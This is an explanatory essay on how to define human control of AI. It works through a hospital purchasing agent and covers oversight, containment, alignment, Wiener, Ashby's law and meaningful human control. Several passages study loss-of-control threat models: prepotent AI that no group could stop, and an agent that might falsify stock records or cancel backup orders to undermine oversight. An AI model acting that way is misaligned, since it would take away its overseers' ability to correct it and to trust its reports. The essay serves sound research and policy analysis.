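# Defining whether an AI system is under human control

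## What the question asks

Human control of artificial intelligence is the idea that people should decide what AI systems do and should be able to change or stop them. Regulators, companies and researchers all appeal to it, including many who agree on little else about AI. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wrote that Microsoft AI wants to explore how the most advanced systems can "keep humanity in control". But these groups agree less than they appear to, because people rarely state what they mean by "control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, surveyed the literature on how humans might lose control through AI and found that even long discussions of the subject often do not define what people would be losing.

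Suppose a hospital buys its medicines through an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. The agent forecasts demand and places orders with suppliers. A pharmacist can cancel any order, but nobody has cancelled one in the past year. Is the agent under human control?

A year without cancellations does not settle whether the agent is under human control, because it is consistent with at least three situations. Perhaps the pharmacist checks every order against what the wards need, and the agent has ordered well. Perhaps several hundred orders arrive each day and the pharmacist stopped reading them in the spring. Or perhaps the pharmacist reads them all but cannot judge whether the forecast behind an order for antibiotics is sound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, describes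 this last problem more generally, noting that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. A hospital that has let its purchasing staff go would be in that position.

More facts about the hospital would help, but which facts matter depends on what someone means by saying the agent is "under human control". The phrase leaves much of that unspecified.

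### Who controls what, and how reliably

"Human" could refer to several parties here. The pharmacist uses the agent, the hospital operates it, a software company developed it, and its actions affect patients and the wider public. These parties have different powers over the agent. For example, the company can change how the agent ranks suppliers. The pharmacist cannot, and may never hear of the change.

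Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, recommends asking throughout, "who is controlling whom or what?" Nyholm breaks control into at least five aspects: whether the thing follows a person's values, wishes or instructions; whether the person understands it; whether the person can monitor it; whether, and how precisely, the person can intervene; and whether the person can change or stop it. Someone who had all of these in full, in every circumstance, would have as much control as anyone can have. More often, control is divided among several people and nobody has all of it. At the hospital, the pharmacist monitors and intervenes, the company's engineers understand the software, and the management can end the contract.

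The difficulty remains when the named controller is an institution. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat an institution as a single human stakeholder only if it is organised and agreed enough to be modelled as one person, and they leave open when that condition holds. For example, a finance director who wants to hold less stock and a ward manager who wants more may both speak for a hospital. Critch and Krueger also expect the number of claimants to grow as the system becomes more powerful, because outsiders will want a share in it and its creators may disagree about how to use it.

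The object of control is just as unclear. In the hospital it might be any of these:

- an action, such as one order for insulin
- a system, the agent itself, which the management can switch off
- a situation, namely whether the hospital has the medicines it needs
- the future, including whether the hospital could ever go back to buying medicines some other way

Critch and Krueger define control as people's capacity to keep or regain "control of a situation involving an AI system", especially when they can no longer understand the system or instruct it in the usual ways. The definition is circular, so it does not explain what control is, but it shifts attention from the AI system to the situation. Chin and colleagues shift it further. They observe that much of the literature is about losing control of the AI, whereas people ultimately care about things like a reliable food supply, and that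 people can lose control of those things without any AI gaining it.

People can control an AI system without controlling the outcomes it affects, and the reverse is also possible. A hospital that switches off its purchasing agent has controlled the system, but its shelves will still empty if nobody on the staff still knows how to buy medicines. A hospital with six months of stock in a warehouse might have very little control over its agent and still control its supplies. As an extreme case, Critch and Krueger define "prepotent" AI as technology whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of humans could then stop or reverse. People would then lose control of the future, and a pharmacist's veto over single orders has almost no bearing on that.

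Finally, control can be more or less reliable. Nyholm calls it more robust when a person can keep it in a wider range of circumstances. A skilled driver stays in control of a car in bad weather or when tired, while a weaker driver may manage only in good conditions. A pharmacist who would catch a wrong order on a quiet day might miss it during a national shortage, or might be on leave when the shortage comes. A year without cancellations is weak evidence about such days if the year included few of them. The reliability required also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever sets the goal and to the context, and give the example of engineers who want equipment to be running 95 per cent of the time. A hospital might accept 95 per cent reliability in its supply of paper towels but not in its supply of insulin.

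More control does not always mean more safety. Control can be direct, as with a steering wheel, or indirect, as with instructions to a chauffeur, and direct control has its own dangers. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys every order at once may stop in the middle of traffic and cause a crash, so the passenger can have a lot of control over the car's actions but less over the outcome.

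The original sentence can make several different claims, depending on how its missing details are filled in. It could mean that the pharmacist can prevent any single wrong order on an ordinary day, or that the hospital can keep itself supplied whatever the agent does, and either claim could be true while the other is false.

### Control, oversight, containment and alignment

Three neighbouring words often stand in for control, and each means something else.

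Regulators use the term "oversight" most. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point to the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the OECD's AI principles as texts that rely on human supervision of AI although its central terms remain vague. After reviewing how writers on management and on AI use the words, they distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing and purpose. Control consists of technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones.

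Manheim and Homewood's example of control is a car's fuel injection pump, which works too fast for anyone to watch, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Their example of oversight is a bank that discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it. In the hospital, a rule that blocks any order above a set quantity is control, and a quarterly audit of invoices is oversight. Oversight can also take place before a system is in use. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system before release to find its faults, as oversight because finding a fault does not remove it. In their view, oversight can prevent harm only if there is a control that someone can apply.

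The pharmacist's role is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, an automated factory line with a human inspector who rejects bad products. One can describe it as a line and a person overseeing it, or as a single system of people and machines with a control inside it. They leave the choice to the management, but ask it to state clearly how the supervision works and what it is for. Similarly, a pharmacist who cancels an order before it ships is either overseeing the agent or serving as the control within the hospital's ordering system. So a hospital might truthfully report that its ordering is under control and still be unable to claim the same of its agent. Neither description helps if the pharmacist's power to cancel is only a formality. Manheim and Homewood see only "a veneer of human oversight" when a person's job is merely to approve what a computer has already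 decided.

Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, whatever it tries to do. The hospital contains its agent if the agent's account can spend only a fixed sum each month, and only with approved suppliers. Within those limits, the agent could still order the wrong drug every week, with nobody directing it toward the right one. Common usage blurs the distinction between containment and control. Suleyman glosses "contain" as "secure and control", and Manheim and Homewood list sandboxes, the sealed environments in which engineers run untrusted software, among the technical forms of control. This usage makes some sense because a spending cap does prevent some failures, but the cap doesn't give anyone the power to steer the agent.

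Alignment is the fit between what a system aims at and what some person or group wants. Critch and Krueger describe the alignment problem as ensuring that an AI system behaves well according to the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An aligned ordering agent would aim at what the hospital wants, roughly the right medicines on the shelf and little waste. Such an agent could in principle have no cancel button. The hospital would then get good service but could not change course if its wants changed and the agent failed to follow. Writers use these terms loosely and also disagree about how they relate. Suleyman names containment and alignment as separate tasks. Nyholm's list of the aspects of control begins with whether a thing tracks a person's values, wishes or instructions, which is close to alignment.

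### Wiener's warning

The worry that people could lose control of machines predates current AI systems. In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing wrote, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, that people should expect thinking machines at some stage "to take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described a danger that requires no takeover. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, so a machine must always remain open to human interference.

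Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy based on past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had written it. Wiener thought the program had therefore escaped the "completely effective control" of its maker. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything such a machine did. But if they understand it only long after the machine has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to matter, much as a driver may see a wall and react only after the car has hit it.

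Wiener's argument concerned feedback as well as speed. Human action depends on feedback, so to control a machine we need both an action that would change its course and the information to know that we should take it. Wiener compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a charm to stop the broom may well be in the master's library, but the boy could drown before finding it.

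The next example is the one later writers have repeated most. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory does as programmed, and unsalable bottles pile up until they bankrupt the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Events move slowly enough for a person to respond, and the owner has the authority to halt the line on any day of those six months, but doesn't know that it is time to do so. The hospital's pharmacist may be in the same position.

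Wiener warned that if we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere with effectively once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". The warning combines two problems, that we cannot intervene and that we did not foresee what our own instructions would lead to. Each makes the other worse, because a person who can intervene has some chance of surviving a badly chosen purpose, and intervention is less urgent when the purpose is well chosen.

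Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or derived from those by the programmer's rules (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). This fairly answers the fear that machines will form purposes of their own. It does little to help the owner of the bottle factory, because the machine carried out the owner's intentions exactly as specified.

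The rival framings of the question come from Wiener's two complaints. Writers who start from cybernetics and control theory define control as the power to steer toward a goal. Moral philosophers, many of them concerned with autonomous weapons, ask whether a system responds to human reasons in a way that lets a person properly answer for what it does. Researchers who study shutdown ask whether people can correct a system or turn it off without it resisting. Policy writers tend to define loss of control instead. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", though one practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". An alternative to all four is to drop the word "control" and ask about the unforeseen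 consequences of deploying a system, which means putting it to use where it can affect people or things outside its development and testing. The disagreements are about whether anyone can define control without first stating what people want, whether authority to intervene, like the pharmacist's, already amounts to control, and which framing gives a usable answer in a real case, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents.

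## Control as the power to steer toward a goal

The oldest account of control treats it as steering. In *Elbow Room*, a 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an agent controls something if the agent can put it into whichever of its normal states the agent wants. A driver controls a car in this sense because the car turns left, speeds up or stops when the driver wants it to.

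The proposal combines a wish, a range of states and a causal ability. The wish separates control from influence. Wind can carry a football into the net, but we wouldn't say the wind controlled the shot, because the wind doesn't want the ball to go anywhere. The range keeps the standard reasonable, since a driver does not lack control just because the car cannot fly. The ability has to cover the whole range, including states the agent does not currently want. If the steering jams on a long straight road, the car may go where the driver wants for several miles, but the driver has lost control because the car would keep going straight even if the driver wanted to turn. For the same reason, a year of good orders could not settle whether the hospital's pharmacist controlled the purchasing agent. We would need to know whether the agent would have placed different orders if the pharmacist had wanted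 them.

An agent can control a thing without commanding every force that acts on it. Wheeler's handbook chapter *Autonomy*, which draws on Dennett, gives the example of a footballer who cannot control the wind but can allow for it, and even use it, when taking a free kick. Wheeler adds that one can sometimes control a self-controlling system by changing the outside conditions to which it predictably responds. If the hospital's purchasing agent always looks for the lowest total cost, managers could add a notional charge for late deliveries, and the agent would move its orders to more punctual suppliers without anyone telling it to. tsvibt (2022), on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this as X controlling Z by controlling how Y controls Z.

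Engineers and biologists also talk about control in systems where nobody wishes for anything. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* explains how they can do so without attributing purposes to a mechanism. A closed-ended controller, such as a thermostat, has a fixed relation between what it detects and what it does. We may call 20°C the thermostat's "goal", but its wiring explains everything it does without reference to a goal. An open-ended controller selects an intervention because it is appropriate, as a pharmacist does who thinks of borrowing stock from a hospital across town. People who ask whether an AI system is under human control mean open-ended control, with a human supplying the wish.

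### Testing whether a system is steerable

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, turns the causal part of Dennett's definition into a calculation. Suppose two numbers, the "states", describe everything that matters about a situation. Write the pair at time t as x(t). At each step the controller chooses a single number u(t), which we can think of as a push, and the situation then changes by this rule:

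x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the two states would develop if nobody interfered, and B describes how the push affects them. Engineers call such a system controllable if some sequence of pushes can take it from any starting pair of values to any other pair in a finite number of steps.

Running the rule twice shows when this is possible:

x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1)

The controller cannot change the first term and contributes only a mixture of the two columns AB and B. Mixing them can produce any pair of numbers if they point in different directions, but can only move the system along a line if they point the same way. The test is therefore whether the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2, where rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. With two states, further steps add no new directions, so a controller who fails this test cannot reach every state by taking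 more steps.

Here is a system that fails. The first state doubles at every step and the second triples, with no connection between them, and the controller can push only on the first. In symbols, A = diag(2, 3) and B = (1, 0), which gives:

x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 3x₂(t)

AB is then (2, 0), which points the same way as B, so the rank is 1. The controller can set the first state to any value but cannot affect the second. If the second state starts at 1, it triples at each step and passes 59,000 at the tenth.

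Now let the first state feed into the second. The rows of A become (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the second equation changes to:

x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + 3x₂(t)

This time AB is (2, 1), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2 and the controller can steer both states, although it still affects the second only through the first. Suppose both states start at 1 and the goal is to bring both to zero. A push of −14 takes the first state to −12 while the second rises to 4. A push of 24 then brings the first state to 2(−12) + 24 = 0 and the second to −12 + 3(4) = 0.

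This is a small example of what Nyholm calls indirect control. Nyholm observes that nobody can simply will themselves into a good mood, but someone who knows that jazz or a run in the forest usually cheers them up can improve their mood that way.

The calculation shows the steering account at its best. Under this account, two controllers have the same lever and the same authority, but one has control and the other does not, and anyone can check why. Unlike a record of past success, the account also covers situations that have not yet come up.

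But the test assumes that the numbers in A and B are right and that the list of states is complete. If the model contains a coupling that does not exist in reality, the controller will push the first state to −12 and the second will go on tripling. If someone studied the first system but wrote down only its first state, their one-equation system would easily pass the equivalent test, and they would report full control while the state they left out grew without limit. Both assumptions are hard to meet for present AI systems. Nyholm points out that many are "black boxes" because nobody can fully understand the patterns in their neural networks, and that control in a laboratory may not hold outside it.

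A yes-or-no test also doesn't show how difficult the steering would be. If the coupling in the second system were 0.01 instead of 1, the rank would still be 2, but the first push would have to be −905 instead of −14. It therefore helps to treat control as a matter of degree. *Control*, a philosophy poster from Florida State University, measures it by how probable an agent's desire for an outcome makes that outcome, provided that the desire causes it in the normal way. A pharmacist who is so anxious to stop an order that they spill coffee on the keyboard, and thereby cancel it, has not exercised control. The poster distinguishes effectiveness, which is roughly reliability, from the fineness of the control and from its extent, which is how many states of affairs the agent controls. A controller with a very weak coupling has extent but may have almost no effectiveness.

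### Too few responses

The rank test puts no limit on how hard the controller can push. Real controllers can take only a limited set of actions, and in 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby worked out how this limit reduces their control. His law of requisite variety compares the number of disturbances a controller faces with the number of responses available to it.

Suppose a dial has twelve marks, numbered like a clock face, and a disturbance leaves the pointer on any one of them. The controller sees where the pointer is, then either leaves it there or moves it one or two marks clockwise. The goal is for the pointer always to finish on 12. The controller can achieve this from 10, 11 or 12, but from 4 it can get no further than 6. By choosing its moves well, it can reduce the twelve possible starting positions to four finishing positions (3, 6, 9 and 12).

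No strategy can reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. Under any one response, different starting marks lead to different finishing marks, so with three responses, a finishing mark can come from at most three starting marks. Twelve disturbances therefore produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes. The controller would need twelve responses to bring the pointer to the same mark every time. These figures assume that the controller can see the dial. A controller who cannot see it, and so always makes the same move, leaves all twelve outcomes possible.

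A person supervising an AI system is in a similar position, with the system's actions among the disturbances. If a more inventive system can go wrong in 120 ways instead of 12, and the person still has three responses of this kind, at least 40 outcomes remain. In practice the person may be worse off, because nobody can prepare a response to something nobody has thought of. The system does not need a humanlike mind to cause this trouble. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on the history of the idea, gives the conditions under which Wiener thought a machine could learn to outplay its maker. The legal moves must be knowable, a clear criterion must score them, and the machine must be able to adjust its play to score higher.

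A controller can also fail by acting too late, as the coupled system above illustrates. The sum of its two states triples at each step, and then the controller's push is added to it. If the controller can push by at most 24 in either direction, the earlier plan of −14 followed by 24 works from a starting sum of 2. But if the controller does nothing for two steps, the sum reaches 18. The hardest possible push then leaves it at 3(18) − 24 = 30, and the next at 66, so the controller can no longer stop it from growing. The two-step delay causes this failure, since the system passes the rank test throughout and the controller's strength never changes.

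A slower and less inventive human can sometimes control such a system. Ashby's arithmetic depends on each response giving a different outcome for each disturbance, and many useful responses don't. If the hospital closes the purchasing agent's account, no order goes out, whatever the agent was planning. That one response produces the same outcome for every disturbance that works through the account. People can also reduce the number of disturbances, for example by restricting the agent to approved suppliers, or add to their own responses by using tools. Those tools may include other AI systems, which someone then has to control as well.

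A response meant to cover everything must work against every problem, including any workaround the system finds, and people must be able to accept the one outcome it produces. For example, a hospital that closes the account still needs medicines. Ashby's law therefore does not rule out human control of more capable systems, but people with few responses need ones that work against many different problems.

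### Setting and getting goals

Governments and hospitals are much harder to describe with a pair of equations. Chin and colleagues therefore borrow from cybernetics but start from a broader definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The "entity" is whoever sets the goal, which could be a person, a company or humanity, and the "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it. The definition concerns whether people can achieve what they set out to do, without mentioning control over another thing, and it has four requirements.

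**Setting and resetting goals.** An entity must be able to choose goals and change them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. By taking another route or booking a later flight, the tourist gives up a minor goal to save the holiday. A tourist who insists on the original plan may lose both. A deadlocked government also fails this requirement, because it has offices and a budget but cannot agree on what to do with them.

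A control loop works only if the system repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. A fault at any stage can break the loop. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but failed to classify her accurately or predict her path. Chin and colleagues also cite Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The rank test relies on a similar assumption, that A and B are correct.

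**Requisite variety** means that the system must have enough capacity for the disturbances it meets, including the capacity to respond in time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will fail no matter how powerful the heater is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and argue that only the second counts. If a hospital lets its pharmacist cancel any order but reprimands whoever causes a delay, the pharmacist may never use that power.

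**Aligned subgoals.** If parts of a system have their own goals, pursuing them must help achieve the system's larger goal, at least where the two interact. A driver's wish to learn the guitar need not concern a delivery company. But if the company pays a bonus for each barcode scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can earn it by scanning a parcel and then keeping it. Tighter rules might prevent this, but they leave drivers fewer ways to cope when a road closes. Chin and colleagues regard this trade-off between alignment and variety as a normal part of running any large system.

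Since the definition concerns people's goals, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if an AI system reduces what they are able to do. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which researchers gave people an AI assistant for solving problems, then withdrew it without warning. Those people then solved 57 per cent of fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. The researchers measured this sizeable gap soon after withdrawing the assistant, so we can infer little from it about whether the skill would come back.

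The same thing happened to an organisation, the payments company Klarna. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and resolving them in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. Klarna shrank its workforce, service on unusual cases got worse, and it later began hiring again. Chin and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety, because the company had mistaken speed on routine queries for an ability to handle everything. By their own criteria, though, Klarna lost control at only one level, because its managers noticed the problem and changed course, as resetting a goal requires.

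AI can also add to the disturbances. Fake evidence is now easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work, so a court may receive more than it can examine. This can happen without anyone taking over the court, and without the AI systems that produced the evidence aiming to do so. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that something similar could happen across a whole society.

Conversely, the definition implies that people can keep control of what they care about without commanding the AI. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog's help without directing each sheep. The delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and still gets parcels delivered on time. A hospital might let its purchasing agent choose suppliers and order sizes freely, as long as the staff check the shelves themselves and can order by telephone when something runs short.

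This works only while the AI leaves those other arrangements intact. If the agent could also falsify the stock records or cancel the telephone orders, the hospital would be relying on the agent. Chin and colleagues accept that if a system could completely undermine human oversight, people would be unable to achieve their goals, however well they ran their own affairs. Their account is most useful for the many cases in which a system cannot completely undermine oversight.

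### How much control to want

None of this shows that people should have as much control as possible. Under Dennett's definition, one person can control another, as a skilled manipulator controls a victim. Nyholm objects to the assumption, common in writing about AI, that control is always good and its loss always bad. Nyholm argues that people often value self-control for its own sake, but regard one adult's attempt to control another as wrong in itself, even when nobody gets hurt.

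If we think of an AI system as an extension of its user's agency, then controlling it resembles self-control, and an organisation that keeps its systems under control deserves some credit. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but thinks that complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person would still symbolise one person controlling another. This creates a dilemma, because it might be unsafe to lack control over the robot and distasteful to have it. Nyholm advises against making robots humanlike without a very good reason.

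According to Chin and colleagues' summary, Vacek replied in 2023 that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Complete control would defeat much of the purpose of using AI, since anyone who had to decide every detail of what a system does, and when, might as well do the work themselves. Vacek also disputes that controlling other people is wrong by default. On this view, the purpose of a role sets the limits of acceptable control. The head of a research project, for example, should make sure that its members do the work they agreed to, but should not interfere with their religion.

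The reply seems right for a purchasing agent, and it fits with the shepherd and the delivery company. It does less to settle the case of the humanlike robot, because Vacek leaves open whether the robot's owner is more like a reasonable employer or a domineering partner.

### Control, success and power

One might object that "setting and getting goals" is just a description of success, or of power, under another name.

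The charge about success is the easier one to answer. Someone who wins the lottery achieves a goal without being in control, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to get rich. People who want the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but this doesn't count as control either, because Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion. An entity can also be in control and fail. Chin and colleagues represent being in control as a function that takes a goal and a system and returns yes or no, and the answer can be yes even if the entity misses the goal. For example, a hospital with careful staff, spare stock and two suppliers for every drug might still run out of one drug if both suppliers' factories burned down in the same week. Control depends on what would have happened across a range of circumstances, rather than on the actual outcome. The definition doesn't specify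 how wide that range must be, so two inspectors with different standards could disagree about the same hospital.

Power is harder to separate from control. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that wealth expands what people can do, and with it the goals they can plausibly set, so some power is necessary to control almost anything. But more power does not always mean more control. A billionaire who sets out to live to 200 is not in control of that goal, while a pensioner who wants to keep a small garden may well be in control of theirs.

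The pensioner's case points to a more serious difficulty, which is that people might gain control just by wanting less. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot obtain chemotherapy drugs, so the hospital stops offering chemotherapy. It now sets only attainable goals and reliably achieves them. Has it regained control? Chin and colleagues cannot say that dropping a goal is always a failure, because they consider it sensible for a jobseeker to reset their goals by giving up the search and retiring early.

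They could reply that an entity can be in control of one goal and not of another, so the hospital has lost control of providing chemotherapy whatever else it does. This works well as long as someone names the goal beforehand. They could also reply that replacing good goals with worse ones is itself a failure of goal-setting, but then someone has to say which goals are worse.

Dennett's definition, by contrast, requires an ability to reach any of the normal states, so a hospital that can no longer obtain chemotherapy drugs has lost some control even if it has stopped wanting them. The difficulty is then deciding which states are normal. A car's design more or less settles this, but somebody has to draw up the list for a hospital, and managers who were willing to shrink their goals could shrink the list as well.

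## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent orders a blood thinner at ten times the usual strength, nobody notices, and a patient dies. Under the steering account, we would ask whether anyone could have changed the result. The patient's family would probably ask who should be held responsible for the death. Writers on "meaningful human control" start from the family's question. They use the phrase to mean enough control that we can properly hold a human responsible for what a system does.

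### The responsibility gap

The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. Article 36 held that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. By 2014 the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks.

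The word "meaningful" rules out token control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote an early primer on the idea, gave the example of a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". In 2016 Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes set out more specific requirements in a briefing for the UN talks. They said the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the weapon works and where it will operate. People should also be able to act and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises these requirements.

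The problem behind these demands is the "responsibility gap", a term from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Suppose a drone picks its own target and kills civilians in a village. The commander reasonably expected it to spare them and could not call it back. The programmers could not have predicted how it would behave there. Nobody can sensibly blame the drone. A serious wrong has occurred, but there may be no one we can fairly hold responsible.

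Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a law naming the commander as the responsible party would be unfair to a commander who lacked the relevant knowledge or opportunity, and that courts might struggle to enforce it. They want people to have enough control to deserve the blame, and they draw on the philosophy of free will to define how much is enough.

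### From persons to systems

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances and be the person's own.

Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured neighbour in the street and recognise a strong reason to help, yet be unable to leave the house. The process behind their behaviour does not respond to that reason, so the first condition fails. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process someone else installed, so the second condition fails. To make a process their own, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who settles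 an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition and remains responsible for the result.

Guidance control requires less than control in Dennett's sense. Suppose a learner driver turns right because a sign points right, in a car whose instructor would have forced a right turn anyway. The learner could not have made the car go left, but is still responsible for the turn, having turned right for a good reason and being someone who would have tried to turn left if the sign had pointed left.

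Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from individuals to systems of people and machines. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. When a commander sends out a drone, that process includes the commander's judgement, the programmers' code, the drone's sensors and the rules for using it. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions then apply to the whole arrangement.

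**Tracking** replaces responsiveness to reasons. A system under meaningful human control must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate a person from the effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have varied with the facts. Roughly, a system tracks reasons if both of these hold:

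- If the relevant reasons favoured an action, the system would take it.
- If they did not favour it, the system would not take it.

The system has to get the facts right as well as the reasons. A purchasing agent that tracks the hospital's reasons would notice that a manufacturer had recalled a drug and would stop buying it.

A system can produce correct results without tracking the relevant human reasons. A well-known image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. No system responds correctly every time, so someone must also set a threshold for how reliably it has to track those reasons.

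**Tracing** replaces ownership. It requires at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how its use may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

The term "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be incapable of responding to reasons at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With machines, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot who relies on a faulty collision-avoidance system may be blameless if the engineers who designed it did not properly understand it.

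One person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have all the required understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap.

### Two cars and an empty seat

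A system can meet one condition and fail the other. An automated car might brake for children, give cyclists room and obey the traffic laws in almost any weather. It would meet the tracking condition because it responds well to the relevant reasons. But suppose the manufacturer advertises the car as self-driving and states in the manual that the driver must supervise it at all times. The engineers know about its rare failures and consider them the driver's responsibility. The driver accepts responsibility but does not know that the failures exist. Unless someone else at the company both knows about the failures and accepts responsibility for them, the car fails the tracing condition.

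Suppose a prototype car often mistakes cyclists for road signs. Its chief engineer knows this and wants the car to avoid cyclists, but takes it onto a public road anyway, accepting the blame for whatever happens. We can trace the car's behaviour to someone who fully understands it, but the car does not reliably respond to the most important reason in this situation, which is to avoid cyclists.

Two ways to fix the prototype are to improve its vision and to give it a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the second remedy because they require a system to respond only to the reasons that come up where it operates. A driverless shuttle in a closed lane could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody on board or watching, if someone at the company understands the shuttle and accepts responsibility for it.

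A system that a person can switch off may still not be under meaningful human control. The hospital's pharmacist can cancel any order. But if the agent ignores shortages, the pharmacist cannot tell a sound forecast from a bad one, and the software company thinks that checking forecasts is the pharmacist's job, then neither condition holds.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view falls between two others in the debate over autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that commanders can exercise control at a distance, but doubt that the procedures are enough. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether it can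 comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off immediately. Commanders may be unable to judge these things even if it is officially their duty.

### Four things to check

An instruction to "track the relevant reasons" is hard for an engineer to apply, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work toward. It illustrates them with an automated car and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The table gives examples of what an engineer might check.

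| Property | Automated car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of use, moral as well as technical, and stays inside it | Does a written specification cover moral considerations as well as roads and weather, and does anything stop the car from leaving that domain? | Did applicants as well as employers help to decide what fair selection means, and does the software stay within those limits? |
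| The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task and of each other | Does the driver know when the car is steering, and does the car register when the driver has taken over? | Does the score for "teamwork" measure what the employer and the applicants mean by the word? |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Does a warning leave the driver enough time to respond? | Does the manager assess the candidates or just sign off the list? |
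| The system's actions link to people who are aware of their responsibility | After a crash, can investigators find the decisions that led to it? | Can the employer find out who set the pass mark, and did that person know what depended on it? |

The first property extends an idea carmakers already use, the set of conditions in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it *ought* to work. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use. Engineers can enforce some limits directly, such as with software that keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and they are hard to quantify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore expect the boundary to stay blurred and leave humans to decide whether to cross it.

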